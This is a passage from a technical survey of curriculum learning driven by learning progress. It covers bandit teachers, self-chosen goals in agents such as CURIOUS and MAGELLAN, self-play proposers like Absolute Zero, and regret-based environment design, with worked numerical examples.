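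$$\alpha\,\big\|\mathbb{E}[\nabla L]\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}(\nabla L)$$

The first term is the real expected progress on the task, and the second measures how much the gradient varies between batches. When two tasks offer equal real progress, prediction gain is higher for the noisier one. Self prediction gain removes this bias by testing the student on a fresh batch from the same task, but the second sample makes the measurement more variable. Target prediction gain tests the student on the hardest task, where early training may produce no visible improvement.

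Other measures track how much information the student network's weights hold. They are based on the minimum description length principle, under which a model should become more complex only if this shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the model. An increase in complexity should therefore indicate that the student has learned something that generalises. To measure complexity, the researchers trained networks that keep a probability distribution over each weight. Complexity is the KL divergence of these distributions from a prior, and variational complexity gain is its increase after one update. A variant estimates this increase from the gradient.

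The researchers tested the measures on three sets of tasks, with ten runs for each:

- **Text prediction.** Eleven artificial sources imitated the King James Bible with increasing amounts of structure. Most complexity-based teachers moved quickly to the most structured source. Teachers that used the loss went the same way more slowly.
- **Repeated copying.** The student had to copy a sequence of 1 to 13 items between 1 and 13 times, which made 169 tasks. The gradient version of complexity gain solved the hardest task about twice as fast as uniform sampling, in which every task is equally likely. Prediction gain was somewhat faster than uniform sampling, while three other measures were much worse. Students that trained only on the hardest task learned nothing.
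- **Question answering.** On 20 reasoning tasks called bAbI, prediction gain beat uniform sampling in both speed and the number of tasks completed. Most other measures did no better than uniform sampling, or did worse.

"Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks" found that prediction gain was the most consistent measure for ordinary networks, despite its bias, but uniform sampling was also hard to beat. The paper suggests that the tasks on which a student is improving fastest already dominate its gradients, so uniform training contains an implicit curriculum, though it wastes many samples.

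### Scores, slopes and forgetting

*Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) also applied the idea to reinforcement learning. The teacher's reward is the change in the student's score on a task since it last practised that task. A single change is noisy, so one version of the teacher uses the slope of a straight line fitted to the last several scores. If four successive scores are 0.20, 0.26, 0.29 and 0.37, the slope is 0.054 per session, whereas the individual changes range from 0.03 to 0.08. The teacher keeps a running average of the slopes for each task and favours tasks where the average is large.

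Several versions of the teacher beat the best hand-designed curriculum on adding nine-digit numbers. When the lengths of the two numbers could vary separately, the manual curriculum was hard to beat and uniform sampling was competitive. In a Minecraft maze with walls and lava, an agent that trained only on the hardest of five stages made no progress, and learning was slow with uniform sampling. The teacher roughly matched a hand-tuned curriculum there. Each result comes from three runs.

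The teacher used the absolute value of the slope so that it would return to tasks the student was forgetting, which a teacher that counted only gains would have avoided. Using the absolute value improved almost every version in the addition experiments.

An agent rewarded for absolute progress could gain reward by forgetting tasks and relearning them. The teacher's student doesn't have this incentive, because its own reward still depends on success. A teacher that planned far ahead could in principle increase its reward by letting the student's skills decay and then restoring them, but the bandit teachers here only react to recent scores.

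Choosing the task with the steepest learning curve doesn't guarantee a good order of tasks. *Rethinking Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning through the Cooperative Mechanics of Experience* (2024) describes problems where a teacher that chooses this way fails, while a method that accounts for the order of experiences finds an optimal or near-optimal sequence.

### Minecraft at a larger scale

In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) told a Minecraft agent which of 107 items to obtain. The agent had five minutes for each item and earned a reward of 1 for success. Many items require tools that the agent must make first.

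The researchers chose learning progress over the common rule of practising tasks with an intermediate success rate. For example, an agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If that happens in 20% of episodes, its success rate stays at 20% even after it has mastered the task, and a teacher following the common rule keeps assigning planks. A teacher that tracks learning progress switches to other tasks because the success rate has stopped improving.

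Measuring progress requires a choice of time gap Δt between the earlier and later scores. A short gap mostly picks up noise, and a long one misses recent changes. With n attempts per measurement, the expected squared error is approximately

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n\,\Delta t^2} + \frac{1}{4}\,\mu''^2\,\Delta t^2$$

where σ² is the variance of a single attempt and μ″ is the curvature of the learning curve. The best gap is (8σ²/nμ″²)<sup>1/4</sup>, so even sixteen times as many attempts only halve it. In practice, the researchers used two running averages of the success rate, a fast one and a slow one, and took the difference.

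With uniform sampling, the agent learned to obtain 17 items at least 5% of the time. Adding a bonus for collecting any listed item, regardless of the current command, raised the number to 43. Restricting the bonus to items that the agent could not yet obtain reliably raised it to about 70, and adding the teacher raised it to 82. The teacher accounts for about 12 of the 65 extra items, and the other 53 or so come from the bonus, which was part of the agent's own reward. No run used the teacher without the bonus. Each figure comes from a single run, which took 21 days on 32 GPUs, and the researchers present the work as partial.

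A teacher that counted only improvements reached 79 items, but its agent repeatedly forgot skills. Practice on saplings, for example, kept the agent at the surface, where it improved at other surface tasks, so the teacher assigned more of those. Meanwhile the agent lost its underground skills. The teacher assigned underground tasks again only when the agent began to improve at them, about 1,000 to 2,000 updates later. The version with absolute progress assigned them again as soon as the agent's performance on them declined.

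### One round of task selection

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, kept this teacher but dropped the bonus, so progress affected only the choice of tasks. They first correct each success rate for luck. If random actions succeed 20% of the time, a measured rate of 36% becomes (0.36 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.20. The corrected rate then updates a recent average, which in turn updates a gradual one. With a smoothing constant of 0.1, each new average is 90% of its old value plus 10% of the new input. Finally, the teacher computes

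$$LP = \big|f(p_{recent}) - f(p_{gradual})\big|, \qquad f(p) = \frac{0.9\,p}{0.8\,p + 0.1}$$

The function f stretches differences at low success rates, because the researchers care more about new skills than about perfecting old ones. The following example has five tasks on which random actions never succeed:

| Task | Old averages (recent, gradual) | Latest success rate | New averages | LP | Share of practice |
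|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.900, 0.900 | 0 | 12.6% |
| Improving from a low level | 0.10, 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.120, 0.057 | 0.199 | 34.9% |
| Improving from a high level | 0.70, 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.720, 0.657 | 0.013 | 14.2% |
| Declining | 0.30, 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.270, 0.432 | 0.104 | 25.7% |
| Never solved | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 12.6% |

To get the last column, the teacher subtracts the mean LP (0.063) from each task's LP and divides by the standard deviation (0.078) to get z. It then applies a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), and scales the results to sum to one. Kanitscheider and colleagues shift the sigmoid so that it favours roughly the top tenth of tasks. That would raise the largest share here from 34.9% to about 48%.

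Both improving tasks have the same gap of 0.063 between their averages, but the reweighting makes the harder one count about fifteen times as much as the other. The declining task gets a quarter of the practice. If the teacher counted only gains, it would get 15.4%, the same as the mastered task. In either case, the teacher's signal is the same for the mastered task and the never-solved one.

Zhang and colleagues tested the teacher in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They mixed 15 useful tasks with 90 repetitive ones, such as collecting several pieces of wood, and 1,023 that always counted as failures. Over ten runs, the median agent learned 4 tasks with uniform sampling and 55 with the progress-based teacher, but only 9 of those 55 were useful. The full OMNI method uses a language model to predict which tasks a person would find interesting and cuts the weight of the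 others to a thousandth. Its agents learned 82 tasks, including 14 of the 15 useful ones.

### Choosing problems for language models

Teachers of this kind now also select problems for training language models to reason. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and each correct answer earns a reward of 1. A widely used algorithm, GRPO, then computes an advantage for each answer, which sets how strongly the update reinforces or discourages it:

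$$A_i = \frac{r_i - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

Here p is the share of correct answers in the group. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes no gradient.

*Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the average absolute advantage as the teacher's reward for each category of problem, on the reasoning that larger advantages produce larger updates. *Actor-Curator* (2026) shows that this average equals 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. It is 1 at a success rate of 50%, 0.6 at 90% and 0.2 at 1%. It depends only on current difficulty and ranks problems in the same order as learnability, which is the success rate times the failure rate.

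Difficulty can be a poor substitute for progress. If a model can only guess between two answers to a problem and never gets better at it, the difficulty signal stays near its maximum. The teacher then keeps choosing that problem, much as an agent rewarded for prediction error keeps watching television static. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) distinguishes the two ideas, using "learning progress" only for methods that estimate how training on an example changes the loss. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) adds that even a teacher that reliably finds productive problems may neglect whole types of problem and may not improve benchmark scores.

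*Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes in theory how much such selection can reduce the number of worked solutions a learner needs. It assumes that answers are easy to check but worked solutions are hard to obtain. The algorithm trains a series of models, each on problems that the earlier ones tend to get wrong, and combines their answers by vote. Each model needs to be right on only three quarters of its own problems, because the vote becomes more accurate with every round. The number of worked solutions falls from about d/ε to about d, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d measures the complexity of the class of models and ε is the allowed error.

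If the starting model produces the correct reasoning with a probability of at least 1/C, reinforcement learning requires the models to generate about dC/ε answers without a curriculum and about dC + d/ε with one. At C = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the curriculum reduces the number of answers from 100,000d to 1,100d.

The theory makes no assumption about how difficult the problems are, but it assumes that some model in the class solves all of them, so the learner could in principle learn from every failure. An ordinary teacher cannot assume this, which is why the never-solved task in the example is difficult to handle. The theory is also about selecting problems by failure rather than by progress, so it supports adaptive task selection in general more than learning progress in particular.

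### Looking beyond the next improvement

Pappalardo and colleagues show that choosing the task with the largest expected improvement is optimal under three conditions: all tasks matter equally, training on one task does not immediately affect the others, and that training does not change how much the student can learn later. Real curricula usually violate the last two conditions, since an easy task is often useful mainly as preparation for a hard one.

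Before training starts, their method asks a language model which tasks are likely to help with which others, and which skills suggest that the student is ready for a new task. The teacher combines these judgments with measured progress. The researchers compared it with an ordinary progress-based teacher on individual target tasks in Craftax, a more complex environment based on Crafter. After about 1.5 billion steps, mean success over five runs at reaching a dungeon was 44% with their method and 2% with the ordinary teacher. The corresponding figures were 17% and 0% for holding 64 pieces of wood, and 79% and 0% for placing a furnace. On the wood task, their teacher first assigned smaller amounts of wood, while success on the target was still zero. Agents that practised only the target had no success at the end of training.

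When all 256 tasks counted equally, the language model's advice sped up early learning but made little difference to the final result. It helped more when the agent could reuse behaviour learned for one goal while pursuing another. Mean success was then 31.3% with the advice and 25.5% with the ordinary teacher.

### What the student can acquire

In all the reinforcement learning experiments here, the teacher assigned the task. As in the example of the two doors, its signal therefore did not directly reinforce a preference for instructive tasks in the student. The teacher can still change the student's habits through the data the student learns from. A student that spends most of its time on half-learned tasks may earn much of its reward by searching and trying alternatives, whereas one that repeats mastered tasks earns it by following a routine. The first student might therefore explore more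 on unfamiliar tasks, even though its reward does not include learning progress. In the Minecraft experiment, each completed command was also followed by a new one in the same world. A reward 1,500 steps ahead, the full length of one task, still counted for 22% of its value, so gathering tools for later commands could increase the agent's return. Kanitscheider and colleagues do not report whether the agent did this.

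The bonus in that experiment is a more direct route to capability-seeking. It rewarded the agent for obtaining items it had not yet mastered, and the agent could see a list of those items, whereas an agent with a curiosity reward usually has no such indication of what it has left to learn. The agent could have learned to pursue whatever was on the list, and might continue to do so with its weights frozen, even if that made it somewhat worse at the commanded task. Any such tendency would come from the agent's reward, not from the teacher.

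Besides speed and final score, researchers have measured which skills the student ends up with and how well it retains them. In Crafter, progress-based teaching produced many repetitive skills. In Craftax, two different teachers led to nearly the same skills. When the agent could use only basic actions, it achieved about 94% of the goals that it reached under one teacher under the other as well. The Minecraft agent that forgot its underground skills recovered them quickly, which suggests that the network had kept much of what those skills require.

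There is also evidence that learning transfers between tasks. In the copying experiment, the student's loss fell on many tasks that the teacher was hardly assigning at the time. Matiisen and colleagues report that their maze agent could handle different numbers of rooms if the kinds of obstacles were familiar. These findings concern what a student can do once it has a task. A student shows its preferences between tasks only when it can choose its own goals.

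## Agents that choose their own goals by learning progress

Some agents act as their own teacher, using measurements of their learning progress to pick a goal to practise. Progress then determines what the agent does next, as it does with a curiosity reward, but the policy is rewarded only for reaching the goal, not for making progress, as it would be with an outside teacher. Whether such an agent seeks progress therefore depends on whether the goal selector counts as part of the agent.

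### A robot on a play mat

*Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes an early design called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. A robot learns to predict what its sensors will register after each action, and it chooses the actions from which it expects to learn most. Unlike later designs, this one has no separate policy for reaching goals.

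A robot that tracks only its overall prediction error can mistake a change of activity for progress. Suppose its error is 0.8 when it grips objects and 0.2 when it watches a person move. Each time it stops gripping and starts watching, its error drops by 0.6 although it has learned nothing. Rewarding the robot for drops in error would teach it to keep switching between the two activities.

Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity avoids this by measuring progress separately for each kind of situation. It stores every experience as a list of numbers: the sensor readings, the settings of the action and the readings that followed. At first all experiences belong to one region. When a region holds more than 250, the algorithm cuts it in two along one of the sensor or action values, at the point that leaves the outcomes within each half as similar as possible. Each region has its own predictor, so learning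 one activity does not erase another, and its own record of errors, which it inherits from the region it came from. Progress in region n is

$$LP_n(t) = \bar e_n(t-15) - \bar e_n(t)$$

where ē<sub>n</sub> is an average over roughly the last 25 squared errors, and t counts only the robot's experiences in that region. If the average has fallen from 0.30 to 0.22, progress is 0.08.

The robot lists some possible actions, finds the region each would fall into, and takes the action whose region showed the most progress at the last visit. Some of its actions are random, which lets it discover that a neglected region has become learnable. It considers only the next step, because Oudeyer and colleagues left out long-term planning to make the results easier to interpret.

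They first simulated a two-wheeled robot that had to predict its distance from a toy. The toy's behaviour depended on the frequency of a sound the robot made. In one third of the frequency range the toy moved at random, in another it jumped to the robot, and in the last it stood still, so the distance depended on the wheel speeds. The robot was not told which control was which, yet its first split was by sound frequency, at 0.35, close to a true border at 0.34. It concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump, then on those that made it stand still, and largely avoided those that made it move at random. Over 100 runs, it learned the standing-still case about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random.

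In the playground experiment, a Sony AIBO robot dog sat on a baby's play mat with several toys. It could turn its head, bash with a leg and crouch to bite, and five numbers controlled these movements. Its three sensors detected whether it saw an object, had something in its mouth or had something swinging in front of it. In a typical run, it began with random actions and then just looked around. Next it bit in all directions, then bashed without looking at anything in particular. It then went back to looking, this time around one object. After that it regularly bit the toy that could be bitten, and finally it bashed the toy that could be bashed.

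Each run on the real robot took most of a day, so Oudeyer and colleagues built a simulation from the robot's recorded data and ran it 200 times. In 34% of runs, the robot first spent a period just looking, then went through unsuccessful stages of both biting and bashing before aiming each at the right toy. Every run included a period of regular successful biting, and 78% included one of successful bashing, although nobody had programmed either skill as a task.

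In this design, progress is a number stored with each region. The robot uses it directly to choose what to do, and it updates no network weights, so without the selector there would be predictors but no behaviour. Freezing the predictors would also remove any useful preference for learning. If they stopped learning while the robot kept recording errors, the averages would level off, progress would stay around zero everywhere, and noise would determine the robot's choices. If the stored progress values were frozen too, the robot would keep returning to whichever region had the highest value when they were frozen. Oudeyer and colleagues froze the predictors at intervals in the first simulation, but only to measure their accuracy.

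### Choosing among kinds of goal

Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, separated the choice of a goal from the behaviour that reaches it. Their agent controls a simulated robot arm with two cubes on a table in front of it. Its goals come in modules, each with its own range of targets and its own rule for reward:

- **Reach.** The gripper must get to a point in space.
- **Push.** A cube must get to a point on the table.
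- **Pick and Place.** The cube must get to a point in space, which may be above the table.
- **Stack.** One cube must rest on the other, with the gripper far enough away to show that it is not holding the cube up.

The reward is 0 when the arm has met the goal and −1 otherwise. A single network handles all the modules. It receives the state of the arm and cubes, the target and a code for the current module, and it returns a movement. It learned the four modules in about 250,000 episodes, while a set of separate policies, one per module, needed about 450,000.

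In a tenth of its episodes, the agent tests itself on a random module. Its competence C is its success rate over the last 300 tests on that module, and its learning progress is the difference from the 300 tests before. With N modules, the selector then picks module i with probability

$$p_i = \frac{0.4}{N} + 0.6\,\frac{|LP_i|}{\sum_j |LP_j|}$$

If progress on four modules is 0, 0.15, −0.05 and 0, the agent chooses them with probabilities of 10%, 55%, 25% and 10%. The third module gets extra practice because the agent is forgetting it.

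The same probabilities also determine what the agent learns from its stored experience. In this example, 55% of each training batch would come from episodes relevant to the second module, such as those in which the right cube moved. The algorithm relabels each moment in the batch as if the agent had been attempting that batch share's module. In 80% of cases, it also replaces the target with a position reached later in the episode, so that a failed attempt at one target becomes a successful attempt at another. It then recalculates the reward for the new goal. Learning progress therefore influences the training data both when the arm acts and when the network learns, but it is not part of the reward.

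In the five runs that Colas and colleagues show, the agent always learned the Reach module first and Push second. The order of the other two modules varied because a few lucky successes on one raised its measured progress, which led the agent to practice it more. To test recovery from damage, the researchers shifted the agent's perception of one cube halfway through training. Agents that chose modules by learning progress regained 95% of their earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, while agents that chose at random took 78,000.

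The selector also helped when some modules were impossible because they involved cubes out of the arm's reach. With four possible and seven impossible modules, random choice gives the possible ones only 36% of practice, while the formula gives them about 75% if the impossible ones show no progress. In the experiments, the advantage over random choice grew with the number of impossible modules.

The selector keeps a short record of test results. The network learns only from goal rewards and never receives the progress scores as input. For evaluation, Colas and colleagues froze the network and chose the goals themselves instead of using the selector, so the results show what the network can do when given a goal. Testing its preferences would require a situation in which it could pass up reward, such as a Reach goal beside a cube that it had not yet learned to push. Each step of delay would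 lose it 1 point, so if the arm repeatedly stopped to play with the cube, its score on Reach could not explain that behavior.

### Progress, surprise and an unreliable object

*Control What You Can* (Blaes, Vlastelica Pogančić and colleagues, 2019) added planning. In its main test, an agent had to learn to control its own position and then four objects in a walled arena. The first object was a tool, the second was a heavy box that moved only with the help of the tool, the third did not respond to the agent in half of all episodes, and the fourth moved at random and could not be controlled. The highest possible average success rate over the five tasks was therefore 70%.

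The selector is a bandit, as in many external teachers, and its reward for choosing task i is

$$r_i = |\rho_i| + \beta \cdot \text{surprise}_i$$

Here ρ<sub>i</sub> is the change in the success rate on the task, and surprise is 1 if the agent's prediction error jumped during the episode and 0 otherwise. The weight β is small, so surprise matters mostly at the start, before there is any progress to measure. For example, if the agent bumps into the tool by accident, the tool's sudden movement surprises the agent and draws its attention to the tool.

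After the selector picks a final task, a planner works out which tasks should come first, such as fetching the tool before moving the box. Small networks propose an intermediate target for each of these tasks, and a separate low-level policy carries out each one. Each policy's reward is the negative squared distance to its current target. The agent learned to move itself, then the tool, and then, after about 3.5 million steps, the heavy box. The four comparison methods learned only to move the agent.

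Surprise contributed more to this result than progress did. Without surprise, the agent did no better than the comparison methods, because the networks that propose targets had too few successful examples to learn from. When tasks were chosen at random instead of by progress, the agent still learned but took longer to master the hard tasks.

The selector also had a weakness. Once the agent had mastered what it could, the object that worked half the time attracted most of its attention. The way Blaes and colleagues measure progress explains this. The success rate covers the last ten attempts, and progress is its change from one attempt to the next. After each attempt, one new result enters the average and the oldest one leaves. The average moves by 0.1 if the two results differ, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p) when the true success rate p is constant. Average absolute progress is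 then

$$\mathbb{E}|\rho| = 0.1 \times 2p(1-p) = 0.2\,p(1-p)$$

At p = 0.5 this comes to 0.05, even though the agent is not improving. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 0. Absolute progress over such a short record therefore partly measures learnability, and the agent keeps returning to the unreliable object. Blaes and colleagues conclude that progress keeps their agent from trying too often to improve on tasks it cannot fully solve. Their data on how the agent spent its time support this conclusion for the random object but not for the unreliable one.

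They also separate the selector from what they call the acting policy, which includes the planner, the networks that propose targets and the low-level policies, and takes the final task as an input. The progress signal updates only the selector's values, one number per task. A user who already knew what the agent should do could discard the selector. Surprise, unlike progress, also trains the planner and the networks that propose targets. A frozen acting policy would therefore retain traces of what once surprised the agent, but it would use them to carry out the task it was given.

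### A language model that predicts its own progress

Keeping a separate score for each goal becomes impractical when there are thousands of goals. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to estimate its progress on goals it had rarely or never tried. They used Flan-T5, a small model with 248 million parameters, in a text game called Little-Zoo. Each goal combines an instruction, such as "grow lion", with a list of the objects present. Growing a lion takes at least ten actions, in which the agent must water a seed, feed the plant to a young herbivore and feed the grown herbivore to the baby lion.

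The game has more than 19 million goals. The main experiment used 25,000 of them. 80% of these were impossible, for example because there was no water, and only about one in a thousand involved growing a carnivore. The policy received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and 0 otherwise.

The progress estimate comes from a second version of the same model. It reads the goal and the objects, and it predicts the policy's probability of success. Gaven and colleagues trained it on the outcomes of the latest 5,000 episodes and kept its last 100 sets of weights. The estimated absolute progress on goal g is the difference between the newest and the oldest set:

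$$\widehat{ALP}(g) = \big|C_{\text{new}}(g) - C_{\text{old}}(g)\big|$$

If the model's old version estimates that the policy has a 35% chance of growing a particular plant and the new version estimates 55%, the estimated progress is 0.20. The selector samples goals in proportion to this number, except for a share that it picks at random, which falls from 100% to 20% during training. Because the model represents similar goals in similar ways, a success with carrots also raises its estimated chance of success with tomatoes.

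After 500,000 episodes, agents that used this method succeeded on at least 90% of goals in every category, while agents that chose goals at random or kept a separate record for each goal did not. A selector that researchers gave the correct categories, with all the impossible goals in one group, learned even faster. On goals that were absent from training, the model's predictions of success were off by 0.11 on average, but the average error for carnivore goals was 0.30.

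The policy and the estimator each have their own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to the frozen language model. The policy learns from goal rewards, and the estimator learns to predict success. The agent uses learning progress, the difference between two versions of the estimator, only to select its next goal. Gaven and colleagues tested the policy on goals drawn at random from each category, so the test again measured skill on goals the agent did not choose.

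In one comparison, the policy and the estimator shared an adapter, so both kinds of training changed the same weights. The agent learned more slowly and had not mastered carnivores by the end of training. Such a policy might acquire some information about which goals it can reach, which it would need to recognise where it could learn. But the estimator's training rewards accurate prediction regardless of whether progress is high or low, so it would give the policy no reason to prefer goals on which it was improving.

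### Where the agent ends

The goal selector in CURIOUS, *Control What You Can* and MAGELLAN can be read as a teacher inside the agent. Replaying its choices to an identical untrained policy would produce the same weights, as it would with an outside teacher's choices. A user could discard the selector after training, and the policy would still pursue whatever goal it was given.

In the other reading, the agent is the whole system. Oudeyer and colleagues take this view when they point out that the part that computes rewards can belong to the agent itself. Colas and colleagues contrast agents that obey an engineer with agents told to "do whatever you want, but be curious". An observer would see such an agent leave tasks it had mastered for tasks on which it was improving. If the two doors from the earlier example were goals on its list, the selector would favour door 2 regardless of the reward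 behind door 1, because its formula has no term for task reward. Oudeyer and colleagues mention that a designer could add one by combining progress with other rewards in a weighted sum.

The first reading predicts behaviour better when only the policy is deployed and people set its goals, and the second when the selector keeps running, as it would in a robot meant to keep learning for years. Both readings describe the same weights and training, so they predict different behaviour only if people apply them to different deployed systems.

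Even in the second case, the preference for progress depends on continued learning. If the CURIOUS policy stopped learning while the selector kept testing it, its success rates would settle and measured progress would shrink to noise. MAGELLAN is a partial exception, because it would still assign a progress score to every goal, including unfamiliar ones, if the old and new versions of its estimator were both frozen. In one experiment, Gaven and colleagues replaced all the goals with new ones while the agent was learning to grow carnivores. The selector carried its estimates over to the new goals, and the agent kept improving. A frozen selector of this kind might pick out a learnable goal it had never seen, which is close to what the test with marked doors requires. But its scores would soon be out of date, because they would describe what the policy was learning when training stopped.

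This distinction becomes less clear if the selector is a trained policy. Colas and colleagues suggest replacing their bandit with a second learning agent that sets higher-level goals for the first. If the second agent were rewarded for the first one's progress, that progress would directly reinforce the choices of a network in the system. A user could still remove the second agent, as long as its weights were separate.

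### When one network sets and solves the problems

*Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017) describes a method with two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sets Bob a task by acting in the environment and then stopping. In one version, Bob must reach the state in which she stopped, and in another he must return the environment to the state it was in when she started. The players have the same network architecture but separate parameters, θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub>. Alice's reward for setting tasks may change what Bob practises, but it updates only her parameters. Bob's policy alone performs the real task.

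The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that the proposer and the solver are often the same base language model in different roles. It also explains that the proposer's reward usually favours problems of middling difficulty because a proposer rewarded only when the solver fails would drift towards unsolvable noise, and one rewarded only when the solver succeeds would set trivial problems.

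*Absolute Zero* (2025) trains a single model in this way without any human-written problems. Each problem involves a short program, an input and an output, and the solver works out one of the three from the other two. Running the code shows whether the answer is right. According to *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), the solver earns 1 for a correct answer, and the proposer earns a reward only for problems that the solver sometimes but not always gets right.

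Both rewards update the same parameters. In simplified form, after the model has written problem q and answer y, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\Big[A_P\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(q) + A_S\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid q)\Big]$$

A<sub>P</sub> is the proposer's reward minus its usual level, and A<sub>S</sub> is the same for the solver. Suppose the model solves a new problem in four of eight attempts, and the proposer's reward is the problem's learnability, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If its recent problems averaged 0.10, A<sub>P</sub> is 0.15, and the update makes the model more likely to write similar problems. Absolute Zero compares each reward with a separate average for each role and type of problem, so high rewards in one role don't distort the updates for the other. The roles still share weights, so an update for the proposer also changes the weights the model uses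 to read programs and work out answers.

An outside teacher has no such effect, because ordinary training ignores how the agent's weights influence its future tasks. Here the model draws the tasks itself, so their probabilities p(q; θ) are part of what training changes. With L(q) for the learnability of a problem, the expected update from proposing is

$$\sum_q L(q)\,\nabla_\theta\, p(q;\theta)$$

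This has the same form as the term that training with a teacher drops, with learnability in place of the return. The update still omits the dependence of L(q) on the solver's skill, because it gives the solver's answers no credit for the proposer's reward. The solver therefore has no direct incentive to fail on purpose to keep a problem half-solved.

Proposing a problem is one of the model's own actions, and training reinforces it when the problem is learnable. This comes closer to rewarding a preference for instructive situations than anything in CURIOUS or MAGELLAN, and nobody can remove the proposer without altering the solver. The reward still depends on current difficulty rather than progress. The model may also have this preference only when proposing problems, since its instructions specify whether to write a problem or solve one.

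An experimenter could test whether the proposer's reward affects how the model behaves as a solver by freezing the model and giving it only solver instructions. The model would choose between a problem it always solves and one it solves half the time, with the same reward for solving either. A second model, trained only as a solver on the same sequence of problems, would face the same choices. The proposer's reward would have had an effect if the first model picked the harder problem more often and the second did not.

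## Environment design by regret and the goals it produces

In asymmetric self-play, Alice can set Bob only tasks that she can do herself in their shared environment. Unsupervised environment design lets a teacher change the environment as well. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term. The developer leaves some features of the environment open, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and an algorithm fills them in to suit the agent's current policy. Each complete setting of these features is called a level.

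The simplest method, domain randomization, fills in the open features at random and takes no account of the policy. Random blocks rarely form a proper maze. A minimax teacher picks the levels on which the agent earns least, and it tends to wall off the goal, which leaves the agent nothing to learn from. Dennis and colleagues chose levels by regret, the gap between the best achievable return on a level and the return the agent gets:

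$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\ell) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi';\ell) - J(\pi;\ell)$$

Here J(π; ℓ) is the expected return of policy π on level ℓ. If walls cut off the goal, even the best policy gets no reward, so regret is zero. Regret is high only on levels where the agent does badly and another policy could do well.

### PAIRED, Prioritized Level Replay and ACCEL

PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues, trains three networks. An adversary designs a level, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, each play it several times. The protagonist is the agent the developer wants to train, and the antagonist stands in for the best possible policy. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. If the antagonist's returns are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and the protagonist averages 0.3, the estimate is 0.5.

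The adversary receives this number as its reward. It earns nothing for an unsolvable level, where both agents fail, and a lot for a level that only the antagonist can solve. As the protagonist masters simple levels, the adversary has to build harder ones to keep earning reward.

Both agents learn from every episode they play. The antagonist's reward is the regret, and the protagonist's is the regret with its sign reversed. But the antagonist's return on a given level does not depend on the protagonist's weights θ, so the protagonist's gradient is the ordinary one:

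$$\nabla_\theta\big[-\big(J(\pi^A;\ell) - J(\pi_\theta;\ell)\big)\big] = \nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta;\ell)$$

Regret therefore determines which levels the protagonist trains on but doesn't change its objective on each level. Learning progress plays the same role for the student of a bandit teacher.

PAIRED's adversary is hard to train because it must make many choices before it receives any reward. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) replaces it with random search. The algorithm generates random levels, lets the agent play them, estimates the regret on each and keeps the levels with the highest estimates in a buffer. It then draws training levels from the buffer, favouring those with high estimated regret and those it has not replayed recently. The standard version trains the agent on both new and replayed levels, while the robust version uses new levels only to estimate regret. DeepMind later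 used a form of level replay to train AdA.

Random search rarely finds good levels when there are many features to set. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduces ACCEL, which adds level editing to robust PLR. After the agent trains on a replayed level, the algorithm makes a few random changes to the level, such as adding or removing a wall, and lets the agent play the result without learning from it. If the estimated regret is high, the algorithm adds the edited level to the buffer. The method works only if similar levels have similar regret. Starting from empty rooms, ACCEL built mazes with more walls and longer solutions than PLR did. On mazes designed by people, ACCEL's agents had an interquartile mean solve rate close to 100%, compared with less than 80% for PLR's.

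### Estimating regret without a second agent

PLR and ACCEL have no antagonist, so they need another way to estimate regret. Many versions rely on the value network, which learns alongside the policy to predict the return from each observation o. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, examined the two most common estimates:

$$\text{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} \max\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k,\ 0\Big), \qquad \text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max} - V(o_t)\big)$$

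In positive value loss (PVL), δ<sub>k</sub> is how much better step k turned out than the value network predicted, and λ controls the weight given to later steps. Only better-than-predicted outcomes add to the score. In MaxMC, R<sub>max</sub> is the highest return the agent has achieved on the level, and V(o<sub>t</sub>) is the predicted return.

A simplified case shows what the estimates measure. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1, there is no discounting (γ = λ = 1), and the network predicts a return of v until the episode ends. An agent with success rate p has an average PVL of p(1 − v), because failures count as zero. Its MaxMC is 1 − v once it has solved the level. If the prediction is correct, v equals p, so the average PVL is p(1 − p), which is learnability, and MaxMC is 1 − p, which is the true regret on a solvable level.

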